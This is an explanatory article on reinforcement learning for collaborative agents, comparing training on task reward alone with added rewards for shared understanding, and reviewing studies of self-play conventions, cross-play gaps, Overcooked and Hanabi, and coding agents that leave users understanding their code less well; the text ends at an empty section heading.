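# Training agents to collaborate: task reward alone or with added rewards for shared understanding

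## What task reward and shared understanding mean in training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent takes an action, observes what follows and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm changes the agent so that it collects more reward. Researchers have trained game players, robots and language models this way. Many such agents now have to work with a partner. The partner may be a person, another agent or a simulated partner, which is a program that stands in for a person during training or testing.

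Designers usually score a collaborating agent by task reward, which measures progress on the task or its completion, regardless of what the partner understands. An agent can score well even when it and its human partner have different ideas of the goal, the plan or the state of the work. Some researchers therefore add a term to the training objective that rewards shared understanding. Others expect shared understanding to develop from training on the task itself. Judging between these approaches requires knowing what the reward covers and what understanding the agent and person could share.

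### Reward, return and policy

When a robot assembles a bookcase, the state of the environment at each step consists of the positions of the boards, screws and tools. The robot observes some or all of this state and chooses an action, such as driving in a screw. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed, and training means changing that rule.

The designer might set the reward at 1 when the bookcase stands and 0 at every step before. The learning algorithm then tries to raise the return, which is the total reward over an episode (one attempt, from opened box to finished bookcase), usually with later rewards discounted:

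G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at step 50 adds about 0.61 to the return, and the same reward at step 100 adds about 0.37, so finishing the assembly sooner earns a higher return. Training encourages behavior that the designer leaves out of the reward only if it helps the robot earn reward. If the reward doesn't include tidiness, the robot will learn to keep the floor tidy only to the extent that this speeds up the assembly.

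### Two collaborators and one reward

Now two people, Ana and Ben, assemble the bookcase together and share one result. The instruction booklet has come apart, so they see different instructions. Ana has the pages on the frame, and Ben has the pages on the shelves, the back panel and the bracket that fixes the bookcase to the wall.

Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard formal version of this situation, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has a set of agents and a set of states. Each agent has its own actions and receives its own partial observations. The actions that all the agents take at one step form the joint action, which determines, with some element of chance, the next state. A single reward function R assigns one number to the state and the joint action, and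 the whole team receives that number. Each agent chooses from its own history of actions and observations, and the agents' policies together make up the joint policy π. The aim, in the compact form that *Coordination Matters* (2026) uses, is the joint policy with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the joint action, and E is the average over randomness in the environment and in the agents' choices.

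The difficulty, according to *SACHI* (2026), is that the reward depends on what everyone does, yet each agent must act without access to its teammates' observations, histories or intended actions. The number of possible joint policies also grows very quickly with the number of steps. By Amato's formula, two agents, each with two actions and two possible observations, have 16,384 deterministic joint policies over three steps and more than a billion over four. Learning algorithms sample these policies rather than trying them all, and they may settle on one that relies on a convention, an arbitrary but stable way of coordinating that works only if both partners use it.

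In the most common family of methods, which Amato calls centralized training for decentralized execution, the learning algorithm may use anything available during training, including the true state and the other agents' policies. Once trained, each agent must act on its own observations. This matters for shared understanding because a training program can check an agent's understanding of the task against facts that neither collaborator could see in full.

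*Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives an objective for training an AI system to work with a person. The reward at each step depends on the person's action, the system's action and the interaction so far, but only the system's policy can be optimised. The person's goals, beliefs and expertise form a hidden state that affects what the person does and that the system may be unable to observe directly. In the paper's example, a coding assistant's request for clarification may please the developer less at that moment and still improve the work as a whole. Reward over a whole interaction can thus favour some shared understanding without any added term, provided that a misunderstanding would have lowered the reward before the episode ended.

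### The parts of shared understanding

In training, shared understanding means that collaborators agree on the goal, the state of the task, the plan and each other's part in it, and that what they agree on is accurate enough to act on. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning for agents that work with people, distinguishes the agent's model of the person's goals and capabilities from the person's model of the agent's goals and capabilities, and either model can be wrong while the other is right.

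Suppose a robot takes Ben's place. Its model of Ana's goal is wrong if it assumes she wants evenly spaced shelves when she needs room for tall folders. Ana's model of the robot's plan is wrong if she expects it to attach the back panel last when it is about to slide the panel in before the top. Both also have a model of the task itself, including which screws fit where, whether the glue has set, and whether the bracket is optional. The robot can't directly observe what Ana expects of it, so it has to rely on an estimate of her model. She may also expect something impossible, such as the robot lifting the bookcase upright when its arm can't bear the weight.

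Agreement and accuracy are separate. If Ana and the robot both think the bracket is optional, they would get a perfect score on a measure of agreement alone, even though the bookcase may fall on someone.

Shared understanding also does not require everyone to know everything. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) points out that teams depend on differences in expertise and on knowing who knows what. Ana needs to know that Ben has the page on the bracket and that she should ask before moving the bookcase against the wall, but she does not need to memorize his pages. The paper also argues that access to the same information does not guarantee a shared basis for action. If Ana and Ben each had the full booklet, they would still have to settle which step comes next and who is doing it. The paper uses "understands" to refer to the representations an agent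 maintains and the actions it produces in relation to the team's context, without claiming human-like comprehension. That is the sensible reading here too, since training can act only on an agent's representations and actions.

### Two sources in psychology

The idea comes partly from the study of teams. A mental model is organized knowledge that a person uses to describe, explain and predict the world. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) defines a team as having shared mental models when its members have similar models of their task and of the team. Lim and Klein (2006) explain that this should matter most under pressure, when team members cannot stop to talk and have to predict one another's actions from what they already know. They credit Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993) with the proposal that an effective team shares four such models. Tong (2026), in *From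 Augmentation to Symbiosis*, restates the four for people working with AI. The task model covers goals and procedures, and the equipment model covers how the AI system works and where it fails. The third model covers what each team member is good at, and the fourth covers who does what and when to step in.

Research on human teams has linked the quality of shared mental models to performance. That is a reason to try to develop such models in trained agents. It is weak evidence that this will work, because the 2022 review found it unclear how the concept applies to teams of people and AI agents, how shared mental models form in those teams and how to measure them.

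The other source is the study of conversation. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, start from common ground, the mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people rely on whenever they act together. Grounding is the process by which they add to it. A speaker presents an utterance, and the contribution is complete only once the listener has accepted it by giving evidence of understanding. Suppose Ana tells Ben that the short screws go in the side. Ben may not notice that she spoke, may notice without catching the words, may hear the words but take "the side" to be the wrong board, or may understand her. Silence is poor evidence of which happened, so people look for positive evidence, such as a nod or a relevant reply. In an assembly task, Ben gives similar evidence when he reaches for the right board with the right screws.

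Clark and Brennan count communication as successful when the participants mutually believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". They add that people try to minimise the effort both sides spend in getting there. Both points matter for reward design, because the understanding a collaborator needs depends on the task, and confirming it takes effort. An agent that checked every screw with Ana would be a bad partner even if she ended up perfectly informed.

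A mental model is what a collaborator understands at a given moment, while grounding is the process by which collaborators build and correct that understanding. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) combines the two ideas by treating a task as collaborative when a person and an AI model must jointly construct, maintain and repair their assumptions and solutions.

### The two objectives

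Ana and Ben's afternoon could end in two ways. In the first, Ben reads her pages over her shoulder, says little and builds the bookcase while she hands him parts. The bookcase stands with its bracket in place, but Ana thinks the bracket is a spare fitting. In the second, they finish the same bookcase in the same time, but Ana knows that the bracket stops it from tipping, Ben knows that she plans to keep heavy folders at the top, and each could have predicted the other's next step. A reward for a standing bookcase is the same in both cases. The difference matters a year later, when Ana moves house. In the first case, she unscrews the bracket while the shelves are still full because she doesn't know that it keeps the bookcase from tipping.

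With an agent in Ben's place, the designer can choose between two objectives:

Task reward alone: maximise J(π)

Task reward with an added term: maximise J(π) + λU(π)

U is a measure of shared understanding, and the weight λ sets how much it counts relative to task reward. At λ = 0, the second objective equals the first. Suppose a policy that works silently has an expected task return of 9 and scores 0.2 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1, while a policy that pauses to explain has an expected return of 8.5 and scores 0.9. With λ = 0.5, the totals are 9.1 and 8.95, so the silent policy ranks higher. With λ = 2, they are 9.4 and 10.3, so the explaining policy ranks higher. The order changes at a λ of about 0.71. This threshold depends on the scale of the task reward. If the designer multiplied all task rewards by ten, λ would have to grow tenfold to have the same influence.

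A designer may want the second objective because they value the understanding itself, as in the case of Ana and the bracket, and may accept a slightly lower task return to get it. Or the designer may care only about the task and add the second objective to help the agents learn, because one score at the end of a long collaboration gives little indication of which messages helped. A loss of task return then counts as a failure of the method, whereas a designer who values the understanding itself may have intended to accept that loss.

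All this assumes that somebody can compute U, and how to measure it is a separate problem. Shared understanding can at least be reduced to one number. *Communication to Completion* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this in a simulated workplace of prompted language-model agents, without reinforcement learning. Each agent has an "Alignment Factor" between 0.01 and 1.00 for each of its tasks. It starts at 0.3, and the simulator raises it when a useful message arrives. Progress equals hours worked times this factor, so ten hours at 0.3 yield three hours' worth of work. In such a setting, misunderstanding always slows the work, so task reward alone would already give an agent a reason to clear it up. The case for an added term is stronger where, as with the bookcase, the work can be finished despite a misunderstanding.

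### Three places to put the addition

The formula leaves open where in the training process the addition goes.

An added reward for shared understanding can be given for events, when something happens that should help understanding, such as a useful statement, a well-aimed question, or a movement that makes the next step obvious. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) train copies of the same language model to choose the best option from a table of ratings when each agent sees only part of the table. A true and well-founded statement receives a larger reward the more it raises the probability that teammates should assign to the right option, given their evidence. Tying the reward to a particular message makes learning easier. But this reward is for delivering information, which a teammate may ignore, so the training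 also includes separate rewards for using the information received.

The addition can also be a regulariser, a penalty in the training loss that keeps the policy near some reference behaviour. Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, write out the usual form for a language-model agent that receives suggestions from another agent:

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ U_task ] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

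U_task is the task reward at each step, and π_ref is a reference policy, which might come from records of people who collaborate well. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. Suppose the reference policy asks Ana before drilling 80 per cent of the time. A policy that asks 50 per cent of the time incurs a penalty of 0.32 bits, and so does one that always asks. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference in either direction, whether or not Ana has understood anything, so it promotes shared understanding only as well as the reference behaviour does.

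Nath and Krishnaswamy add a second penalty of the same kind. It keeps the agent's responses close to those the same model would give if it had been told in a prompt that the suggestion would not help. This is meant to stop the agent from adopting a bad suggestion merely because it sounds plausible. They deliberately do not reward common ground in training, because they hypothesize that agents that weigh suggestions properly will reach it anyway. Their method therefore falls between the two objectives, because it adds a penalty to task reward but the penalty includes no measure of U.

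The remaining form is a constraint with a limit:

maximise J(π) subject to U(π) ≥ c

The designer now chooses c, the minimum acceptable understanding, instead of a weight that trades understanding against task reward. With the numbers above and c = 0.6, the silent policy is unacceptable however high its task return. Understanding beyond c adds no reward, which fits Clark and Brennan's idea of a criterion sufficient for the purpose better than a weighted sum does. A common way of training under a constraint still uses λ, but the algorithm adjusts it, raising it while U is below c and lowering it once U is above c. At least one policy must be able to meet the constraint, or the designer is left with no acceptable policy. A weighted sum doesn't have this problem, because it can always rank the available policies.

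## Why an agent can earn full task reward while its partner misunderstands the task

The agent earns the same reward for a standing bookcase whether or not Ana knows what the bracket is for, and training can leave her ignorant for three reasons. The agent may have learned a convention that works only with the partner it trained with. It may be able to finish the job without her, so her beliefs don't affect the reward. Or a single score at the end may not give the learning algorithm enough information to work out which message would have helped her.

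### Two codes that earn the same return

In a very small communication task, one agent, the speaker, sees whether the next step needs long or short screws, each equally likely, and can tap once or twice. The other agent, the listener, hears the taps and fetches long or short screws. Both earn 10 points if the screws are right and 0 if they are wrong.

Two codes solve this task perfectly. In code A, one tap means long and two taps mean short. Code B is the reverse.

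| Speaker's code | Listener's code | Return |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 |
| B | B | 10 |
| A | B | 0 |
| B | A | 0 |

In self-play, an agent plays with a copy of itself or with its training partner, so training ends in one of the top two rows, depending on chance. Suppose the untrained speaker happens to tap once for long screws 55 per cent of the time and for short screws 45 per cent of the time. After one tap, the listener can expect 5.5 points from fetching long screws and 4.5 from fetching short ones, so the algorithm makes it more likely to fetch long ones. The speaker can then expect more points from tapping once for long screws, and the two agents gradually settle on code A. If the speaker had started at 45 and 55 per cent instead, the same steps would have led to code B.

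When a speaker from one training run is paired with a listener from another, they earn 10 if their codes match and 0 if they don't. If each code is equally likely, they average 5, the same as if the listener ignored the taps and guessed. In a mismatched pair, the listener fetches the wrong screws every time, although both agents had perfect scores in training.

Researchers call this second kind of pairing cross-play. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the gap as the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score, which is 5 points here. Most studies produce unfamiliar partners by running one program several times with different random seeds. Wolski and colleagues tested whether these agents are a fair substitute for agents from separately written programs. In one game with one training method, cross-play scores averaged 4.89 for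 agents from the same version of the program and 4.85 for agents from different versions, so the substitution was fair in that case.

Task reward can also favour a private code over a message that anyone could understand. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, analyse a game in which a speaker sees a cat or a dog and a listener must guess which. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The speaker can switch a light on or off, or show the listener the animal, which loses 3 points. In self-play, a code based on the light earns 10 and showing the animal earns 7. With a stranger, showing the animal still earns 7, but the light averages 0 because half the pairings guess wrong every time. An algorithm that maximises the self-play return will therefore use the light, even though a stranger could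 only be sure to understand the animal being shown.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) gives an earlier example of this problem, a game with ten levers in which two players score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give 1 point and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained through self-play settled on one of the nine and failed completely with separately trained partners. The 0.9 lever was the only one that a new partner could have singled out.

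### People in the kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, gave an early demonstration with people. They built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked with five kitchen layouts. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, dish it up and deliver it. Each soup earns both players 20 points, and the researchers counted the points earned in 400 time steps.

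The researchers trained some agents in self-play and others in a small population of agents. For comparison, they recorded people playing together, about 16 games per kitchen, and trained two models to imitate them, each on a different half of the recordings. They then trained another agent with one model as its partner, and used the other model only in the tests, as the simulated person.

The self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves, but with the simulated person they struggled to match even a model that imitated human play. The agent trained with a human model did much better with the simulated person. The simulated person was a weaker cook than the agents, which lowered the score any agent could reach with it. But an agent trained with the simulated person scored far higher with it than the self-play agents did, so weak cooking explains only part of the drop.

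The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model beat the other two types in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01) but smaller than in simulation. That result also depended on excluding 41 games in which people made no serious attempt at the task. With those games included, the advantage just missed significance (p = 0.06).

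They guess that the effect is weaker because people adapt. In the smallest kitchen, the self-play agents kept taking one route to the delivery point even when a person stood in the way. People worked this out and moved, which the simulated person could not do. The score then recovers because the person has learned about the agent, while the agent's expectations of the person remain wrong. In another kitchen, the agents used only the top pot and people used both, so an agent would stand waiting for soup from the top pot while the person filled the bottom one. The team delivered fewer soups because the agent and the person were following different plans.

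### Unfamiliar situations and unfamiliar codes

An agent may score low with a new partner because it reaches positions it never saw in training, rather than because their conventions clash. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately in each of the original kitchens and paired them with one another. They then repeated the training, changing only the starting positions of episodes, which now came from games between different agents. Each agent still trained only with itself.

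| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play after training from varied positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Two kitchens had almost no gap to begin with. In the other three, much of the loss came from positions the agents had never seen, such as a plate on an unusual counter. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game is a poor test of coordination. Their evidence is strongest for Forced Coordination, where the gap fell from 61 points to 8. In Coordination Ring, the gap fell only from 118 to 71, partly because the self-play score also rose.

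All the partners in this table are agents, so a small gap is limited evidence of how well an agent would work with people. Asymmetric Advantages has no gap, yet in that kitchen Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents ignore the pot that people were filling. The two research groups trained different agents, so the comparison is loose, but separately trained agents can evidently share a habit that people lack.

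Gessler and colleagues then designed kitchens in which conventions do matter. The simplest is a longer version of the cat-and-dog game. Only one cook can see which recipe to make, and the other has to cook it. The first cook can press a button that displays the recipe, for a small points penalty. Self-play agents avoided the penalty by leaving an ingredient on the middle counter as a signal. They scored 154 with their training partners and −55 with unfamiliar partners, which kept delivering the wrong dish or stopped altogether. Training from varied positions raised the score with unfamiliar partners only to −17.

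### Which conventions people and agents share

A drop in cross-play shows that agents relied on something private, but not what it was. Two studies from 2026 look for the conventions in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players build a stack in each of five colours, from 1 to 5, and each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. A hint points out every card of one colour or number in the partner's hand. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that doesn't fit.

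*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) calculates how often a play should fail if the player knows only what the hints literally say and which cards are in view. In its worked example, the possible identities of a card have a total weight of 8 and the playable ones have a weight of 3, so the play should fail 62.5 per cent of the time. The convention gap is the average predicted failure rate minus the actual rate. A large gap means that the partner's choice of hints carried information beyond their literal content, but the gap does not measure how much. A partner who simply tends to hint at playable cards will also produce a large gap.

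Human pairs on a public Hanabi site failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the literal prediction. People playing with AI partners failed 16.4 points less often than predicted, but the gap depended heavily on the partner. People took similar literal risks with all three agents, between 38 and 41 per cent. They failed 14.4 per cent of the time with an agent that chose its hints by reasoning about intent, and 34.4 per cent with one that did not. One natural explanation, which the data can't confirm, is that people read more into the second agent's hints than was there.

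The later study, *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026), compared human pairs with a series of trained agents. Agents at the first level learned to read past moves literally, and those at each higher level could read more into them. Level 5 agents scored 24.16 out of 25 with each other, while humans averaged 18.52. The agents' convention gap was 21.7 points, compared with 26.2 for humans.

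People and level 5 agents shared the most common convention, which is to play a card as soon as a colour hint touches it. Based on the literal content of the hints alone, 41.1 per cent of the agents' plays of this kind should have failed, but only 0.8 per cent did. The main difference was in hints about one card that are meant to make the partner play another, which Hanabi players call a finesse. In 193 human plays of this type, the literal risk was 69.6 per cent and the failure rate was 5.7 per cent. Plays of a different card from the one a colour hint touched made up 2.64 per cent of human plays but only 0.28 per cent of the agents' plays, and the agents' failure rate on them was close to the literal risk.

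An agent can therefore score almost perfectly without a convention that skilled people use. Fukushima and Puphal did not pair these agents with people, so we can only predict that a level 5 agent would miss a person's finesse. The human players also come from a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, and casual players may use fewer.

The same study helps explain why the score is such a weak warning sign of misunderstanding. When the researchers blocked the plays that contributed most to the agents' gap, the score fell by 0.39 points, compared with 0.27 when they blocked random plays equally often. Blocking each of the top eight types of play separately lowered the score by a total of 0.77 points, but blocking all eight together lowered it by 1.84. When one convention was unavailable, the agents conveyed much of the same information through others. If conventions can replace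 one another with so little loss in score, quite different sets of them can earn nearly the same return.

### A job the agent can do alone

Suppose the robot that has taken Ben's place can read all of Ana's pages and lift every board. The return is then the same whatever she believes, and explaining may lower it. With a discount factor of 0.99, taking ten extra steps to tell her about the bracket cuts the value of the finished bookcase by about 10 per cent. Training on task reward alone therefore discourages such a robot from explaining.

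In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) measured how much teams in Overcooked work together. They counted handovers in which one cook's action makes the other's possible and the item ends up in a delivered soup. Four published agents, all trained for task reward with varied partners, played with 36 participants in two kitchens. Reward and these handovers were strongly correlated (0.81) in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make soup alone, but only weakly (0.19) in Counter Circuit, where either cook can do everything.

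In Counter Circuit, people kept trying to cooperate by putting onions on the counter for the agent to collect, but 70 to 98 per cent of these offers went unused, depending on the agent. In Forced Coordination, the figure was 37 to 41 per cent. A low number of handovers does not by itself prove misunderstanding, because two cooks may sensibly agree to work apart. An unused offer is better evidence, because the person who made it had a plan that the agent was not following.

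In self-play in Counter Circuit, two agents each earned a reward of 120, but one averaged 10.2 useful handovers and the other 1.8. Biswas and colleagues also ran preliminary training in which handovers earned extra reward. Handovers increased, while task reward stayed about the same. Agents could thus earn nearly the same task reward while working in very different ways.

The human partner can also do all the work. When Carroll and colleagues trained agents from the start with a competent human model, the agents in most kitchens never learned to play well and let the model earn the reward. To prevent this, the researchers had to start training with self-play. The Forced Coordination kitchen was the exception, because an idle agent there earns nothing.

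### One score for a whole conversation

Even when the return depends on what the person understands, the learning algorithm still has to determine which messages affected it. Developers often train language-model agents by running the same request several times and comparing the results. Suppose an agent attempts a travel booking four times and succeeds twice, scoring 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. Subtracting the average score (0.5) and dividing by the standard deviation (also 0.5) gives each success +1 and each failure −1. The algorithm applies that number to everything the agent wrote in the dialogue. In a successful attempt, a good question, a proposal for the wrong flight, and a correction after the user objected would all receive +1. If all four attempts succeed, every message receives 0, even if one of the four users misunderstood what they had bought.

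Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, trained two versions of an agent from the same starting point, using a language model as a simulated user. One version learned only from the final result. The other also received credit for each stretch of work after which the user confirmed something or supplied requested information, and blame if the user asked for clarification, objected or had a change of mind. With the added credit and blame, average success across nine sets of customer-service tasks rose from 34.7 to 40.6 per cent for a smaller model and from 42.5 to 52.7 per cent for a larger one. In a single run, assigning the credit and blame at random erased the gain.

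The improvement was uneven, and on some retail tasks the version trained on results alone did better. The largest gains came on telecom problems, where the user has to carry out steps on their own device and confusion is likely to cause serious problems. The user's reply is still only weak evidence of understanding, since people can confirm something false. *EIBench* (2026) and *MICA* (2026) describe the same weakness of a single final reward in training for emotional conversations, where one reply may calm a user and the next may upset them. Rewards for single messages are meant to address this weakness.

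When weak credit is the cause, the return is highest if the person understands, so a better learning algorithm or more practice may solve the problem without changing what counts as success. But if a private code or silent work earns the highest return, a better algorithm will only find it more reliably.

### The same reward with and without a gap

Task reward permits misunderstanding but does not always produce it. Two of the original kitchens showed almost no gap between agents, and in Forced Coordination reward was a fair guide to cooperation with people. Forkel and colleagues provide the clearest case, because they kept the game and its reward fixed. They trained agents for two-player Hanabi with a standard algorithm that includes an entropy bonus, a regulariser that favours random choices. The bonus does not measure understanding. In the example with the screws, a strong bonus would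 pull the speaker's accidental lean of 55 per cent back towards 50 before it could grow into a code. After training, the researchers had each agent take the action it rated most likely.

Separately trained agents averaged 15.45 points in cross-play with the bonus set at 0.01 and 24.45 with it set at 0.05. With three players, the same change raised the cross-play score from 3.57 to 24.28.

This remedy has limits. When Forkel and colleagues raised the penalty for showing the animal from 3 points to 8, showing it was still the best policy for strangers, with a return of 2. Agents trained with a strong bonus instead bailed out for 1 point. The bonus kept the listener's choices partly random, so the speaker could not count on a right guess after losing 8 points. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the gap closed only when the bonus was so strong that the agents could no longer play effectively.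 All these partners were agents trained in the same way, so their close agreement does not show whether a person could follow their play.

A designer therefore can't infer shared understanding from a high task score, or misunderstanding from training on task reward alone. The score with the training partner is especially uninformative. In two-player Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues' two settings differed by 0.03 points in self-play and by 9 points in cross-play.

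## Measuring whether two collaborators share an understanding

A researcher needs evidence beyond the task score to find out whether an agent's partner has understood the task. Suppose Ana and the robot have just finished the bookcase. The researcher could pair the robot with a stranger, ask Ana what the robot would do next, quiz her about the bracket, or have her move the bookcase without the robot's help. They could also check which facts on a list she and the robot agree on, or ask her how well she understood the job.

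| Measure | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Score with unfamiliar partners | Conventions and habits that suit only one partner | Misunderstandings that do not lower the score |
| Prediction of the partner's next action | Wrong expectations about the plan and about who does what | A wrong idea of the goal while the next steps are routine |
| Comprehension questions | False beliefs about the work and the reasons for it | Knowledge a person can use but not explain, and anything nobody thought to ask |
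| Work continued without the agent | Inability to act on what the agent left behind | Poor understanding that good earlier work makes up for |
| Count of agreed and correct propositions | The particular facts on which partners differ or are wrong | Whether each partner knows what the other believes |
| Self-report | Doubt, effort and discomfort | Confident mistakes |

Cross-play, which scores an agent with unfamiliar partners, doesn't require questioning anyone, and it needs no human participants if the partners are other agents. In Overcooked, cross-play scores revealed habits that self-play scores had hidden. But cross-play still measures only task performance, so it would not show whether any of the robot's new partners had learned what the bracket is for.

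### Questions during the work

Predictions are easy to score, but they need a baseline for comparison. Suppose the robot's next action is to drive in a screw 80 per cent of the time. Ana can then be right 80 per cent of the time by always predicting that action. If she is right 85 per cent of the time, a common correction for chance divides her gain over the baseline by the largest possible gain, which gives her a score of only (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25. The researcher learns more by asking Ana for predictions at points where two plans would lead to different actions, such as just before the back panel goes in.

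Comparing two partners' answers to a list of statements shows where their beliefs differ. Suppose the researcher writes ten statements about the bookcase, and Ana and the robot each mark them true or false. They agree on eight, for an agreement score of 0.8, but only six of those shared answers are correct, so the score for being both in agreement and right is 0.6. The lower score is more useful because partners can agree on something false. Neither score shows whether Ana knows what the robot believes, so the researcher also has to ask her to predict its answers. Unless the researcher weights the statements by how serious a mistake would be, a statement about the bracket's purpose counts as much as one about the colour of the screws.

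*Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected this kind of information from people working together. Twenty-five pairs did the Map Task, a classic exercise in which a guide sees a route on a map and a follower has to draw it on a map that shows only the landmarks. The program interrupted them a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way along the route, and each person spent 10 to 20 seconds recording a description of the team's goal, their partner's intention and their own reasoning. Afterwards, they labelled each of their own actions, using the recordings as reminders. The dataset has 2,987 labelled actions.

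In 13 of the 25 sessions, the guide could watch the follower's drawing in progress. In the training data, people described their partner as "understood and aligned" for an average of 66 per cent of actions in these sessions and 49 per cent in the others. Sessions varied widely, but the difference suggests that seeing a partner's work makes people more confident that they understand each other. The labels record what people believed about their partners, so a pair who confidently misunderstood each other would look well aligned. Finding such a pair would require comparing both people's answers with each other and with the map.

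Chen and colleagues also tested how well six language models could predict a person's next action and choice of labels. The labels helped the models predict behaviour, but the models still had limited ability to infer people's reasoning, so for now their guesses about what a person understands are a poor substitute for asking the person.

### Working code and weak understanding

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, July 2026) provides the clearest evidence of a gap between finishing work and understanding it. The study gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half used an agent that edited their code directly, showed the changes for approval and summarised what it had done. The other half used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general help and snippets of at most five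 lines, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

The researchers did not tell the students that a test would follow. After submitting the game, each student answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions. Six questions tested recall and six tested reasoning. The students then had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone used the chatbot for this extension task, so nobody could leave the writing to an agent.

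Agent users finished the first task faster and more accurately but did much worse on the questions. The table gives the share of correct answers. Cohen's d is the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.8 a large effect.

| Question type | Agent users | Chatbot users | Cohen's d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select names that appear in the code | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.035 |
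| Pick one's own code from two equivalent versions | 0.59 | 0.96 | 1.87 | < 0.001 |
| Give the purpose of a piece of code | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.004 |
| Say what a change to the code would do | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.916 |

The average over the four question types was about 0.67 for agent users and 0.84 for chatbot users. The largest difference was in recognising one's own code, where agent users did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. That question partly tests memory, since people tend to remember what they typed. The question about purpose comes closer to testing understanding, and the gap there was also large.

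The two groups were equally good at predicting the effect of a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the website behaved. The first explanation seems unlikely because chatbot users scored 0.75 on these questions, their lowest score on any type. The study therefore shows that agent users knew less about what their code contained and what it was for, but not that they knew less about how the game would behave.

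Another possible explanation is that agent users faced harder questions because their games were more complete. The researchers checked this with a regression, which estimates how well several factors together predict an outcome. Background knowledge and the choice of tool explained 40 per cent of the variation in comprehension. Adding accuracy on the first task raised this only to 42 per cent, and agent users still scored significantly lower on comprehension. Students with more background knowledge understood their code better with either tool. But when they used the agent, they did no better on the first task than novices did, so one could not tell from the finished game who understood its code.

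### What the extension task measured

The groups scored similarly on the extension task, and the researchers used a further statistical model to find out why. Agent users began with better code, which was associated with a gain of 17.7 percentage points in extension accuracy. They also understood their code less well, which was associated with a loss of 20.4 points. With a remaining direct effect of 6.5 points, their total advantage was 3.8 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval, from −16.3 to 23.9, includes both a considerable benefit and a considerable harm.

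A test of whether a person can continue an agent's work measures both the quality of that work and the person's ability to use it. If Ana inherits a well-built bookcase, she may be able to add a shelf without knowing much about how the bookcase fits together.

The split into gains and losses is less certain than the comprehension scores. The researchers randomly assigned tools but could not do the same for understanding, so some unmeasured ability may have raised both comprehension and extension accuracy. Less practice with the chatbot may also have held agent users back, since they had only a five-minute warm-up with it, while the chatbot group had used it throughout the first task.

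Reviewing the agent's changes did not guarantee understanding either, so accepting a change is weak evidence that a person understands it. The seven students who at some point accepted changes file by file averaged 0.78 on the questions, compared with 0.62 for the six who at some point let changes through by sending another request. Both groups were small, and the first also had more background knowledge. Even so, the more careful reviewers scored below the chatbot users' average.

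The study shows that people can finish a task without understanding the result. But it compares tools, not training objectives, so it doesn't show that adding a reward for shared understanding would help. Even if an agent trained with that reward explained its code well, people might still understand the code less well than if they had written it themselves.

Two studies support the distinction between finishing a task and understanding it. In *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming*, Qiao and Haque (2025) had 18 graduate students add features to existing software with and without GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. With Copilot, the students worked faster and passed more tests, but without a matching gain in comprehension. In a study by the AI company Anthropic, 52 mostly junior engineers worked with an unfamiliar programming library and then took a quiz.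 Those who showed stronger mastery had used AI to build their comprehension as well as to produce code, for example by asking follow-up questions. The quiz tested knowledge of the library, whereas Balepur and colleagues tested what people knew about their own work. A person can learn a library well and still misunderstand a particular program, so a researcher has to decide which kind of knowledge matters.

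### Ratings, preferences and satisfaction

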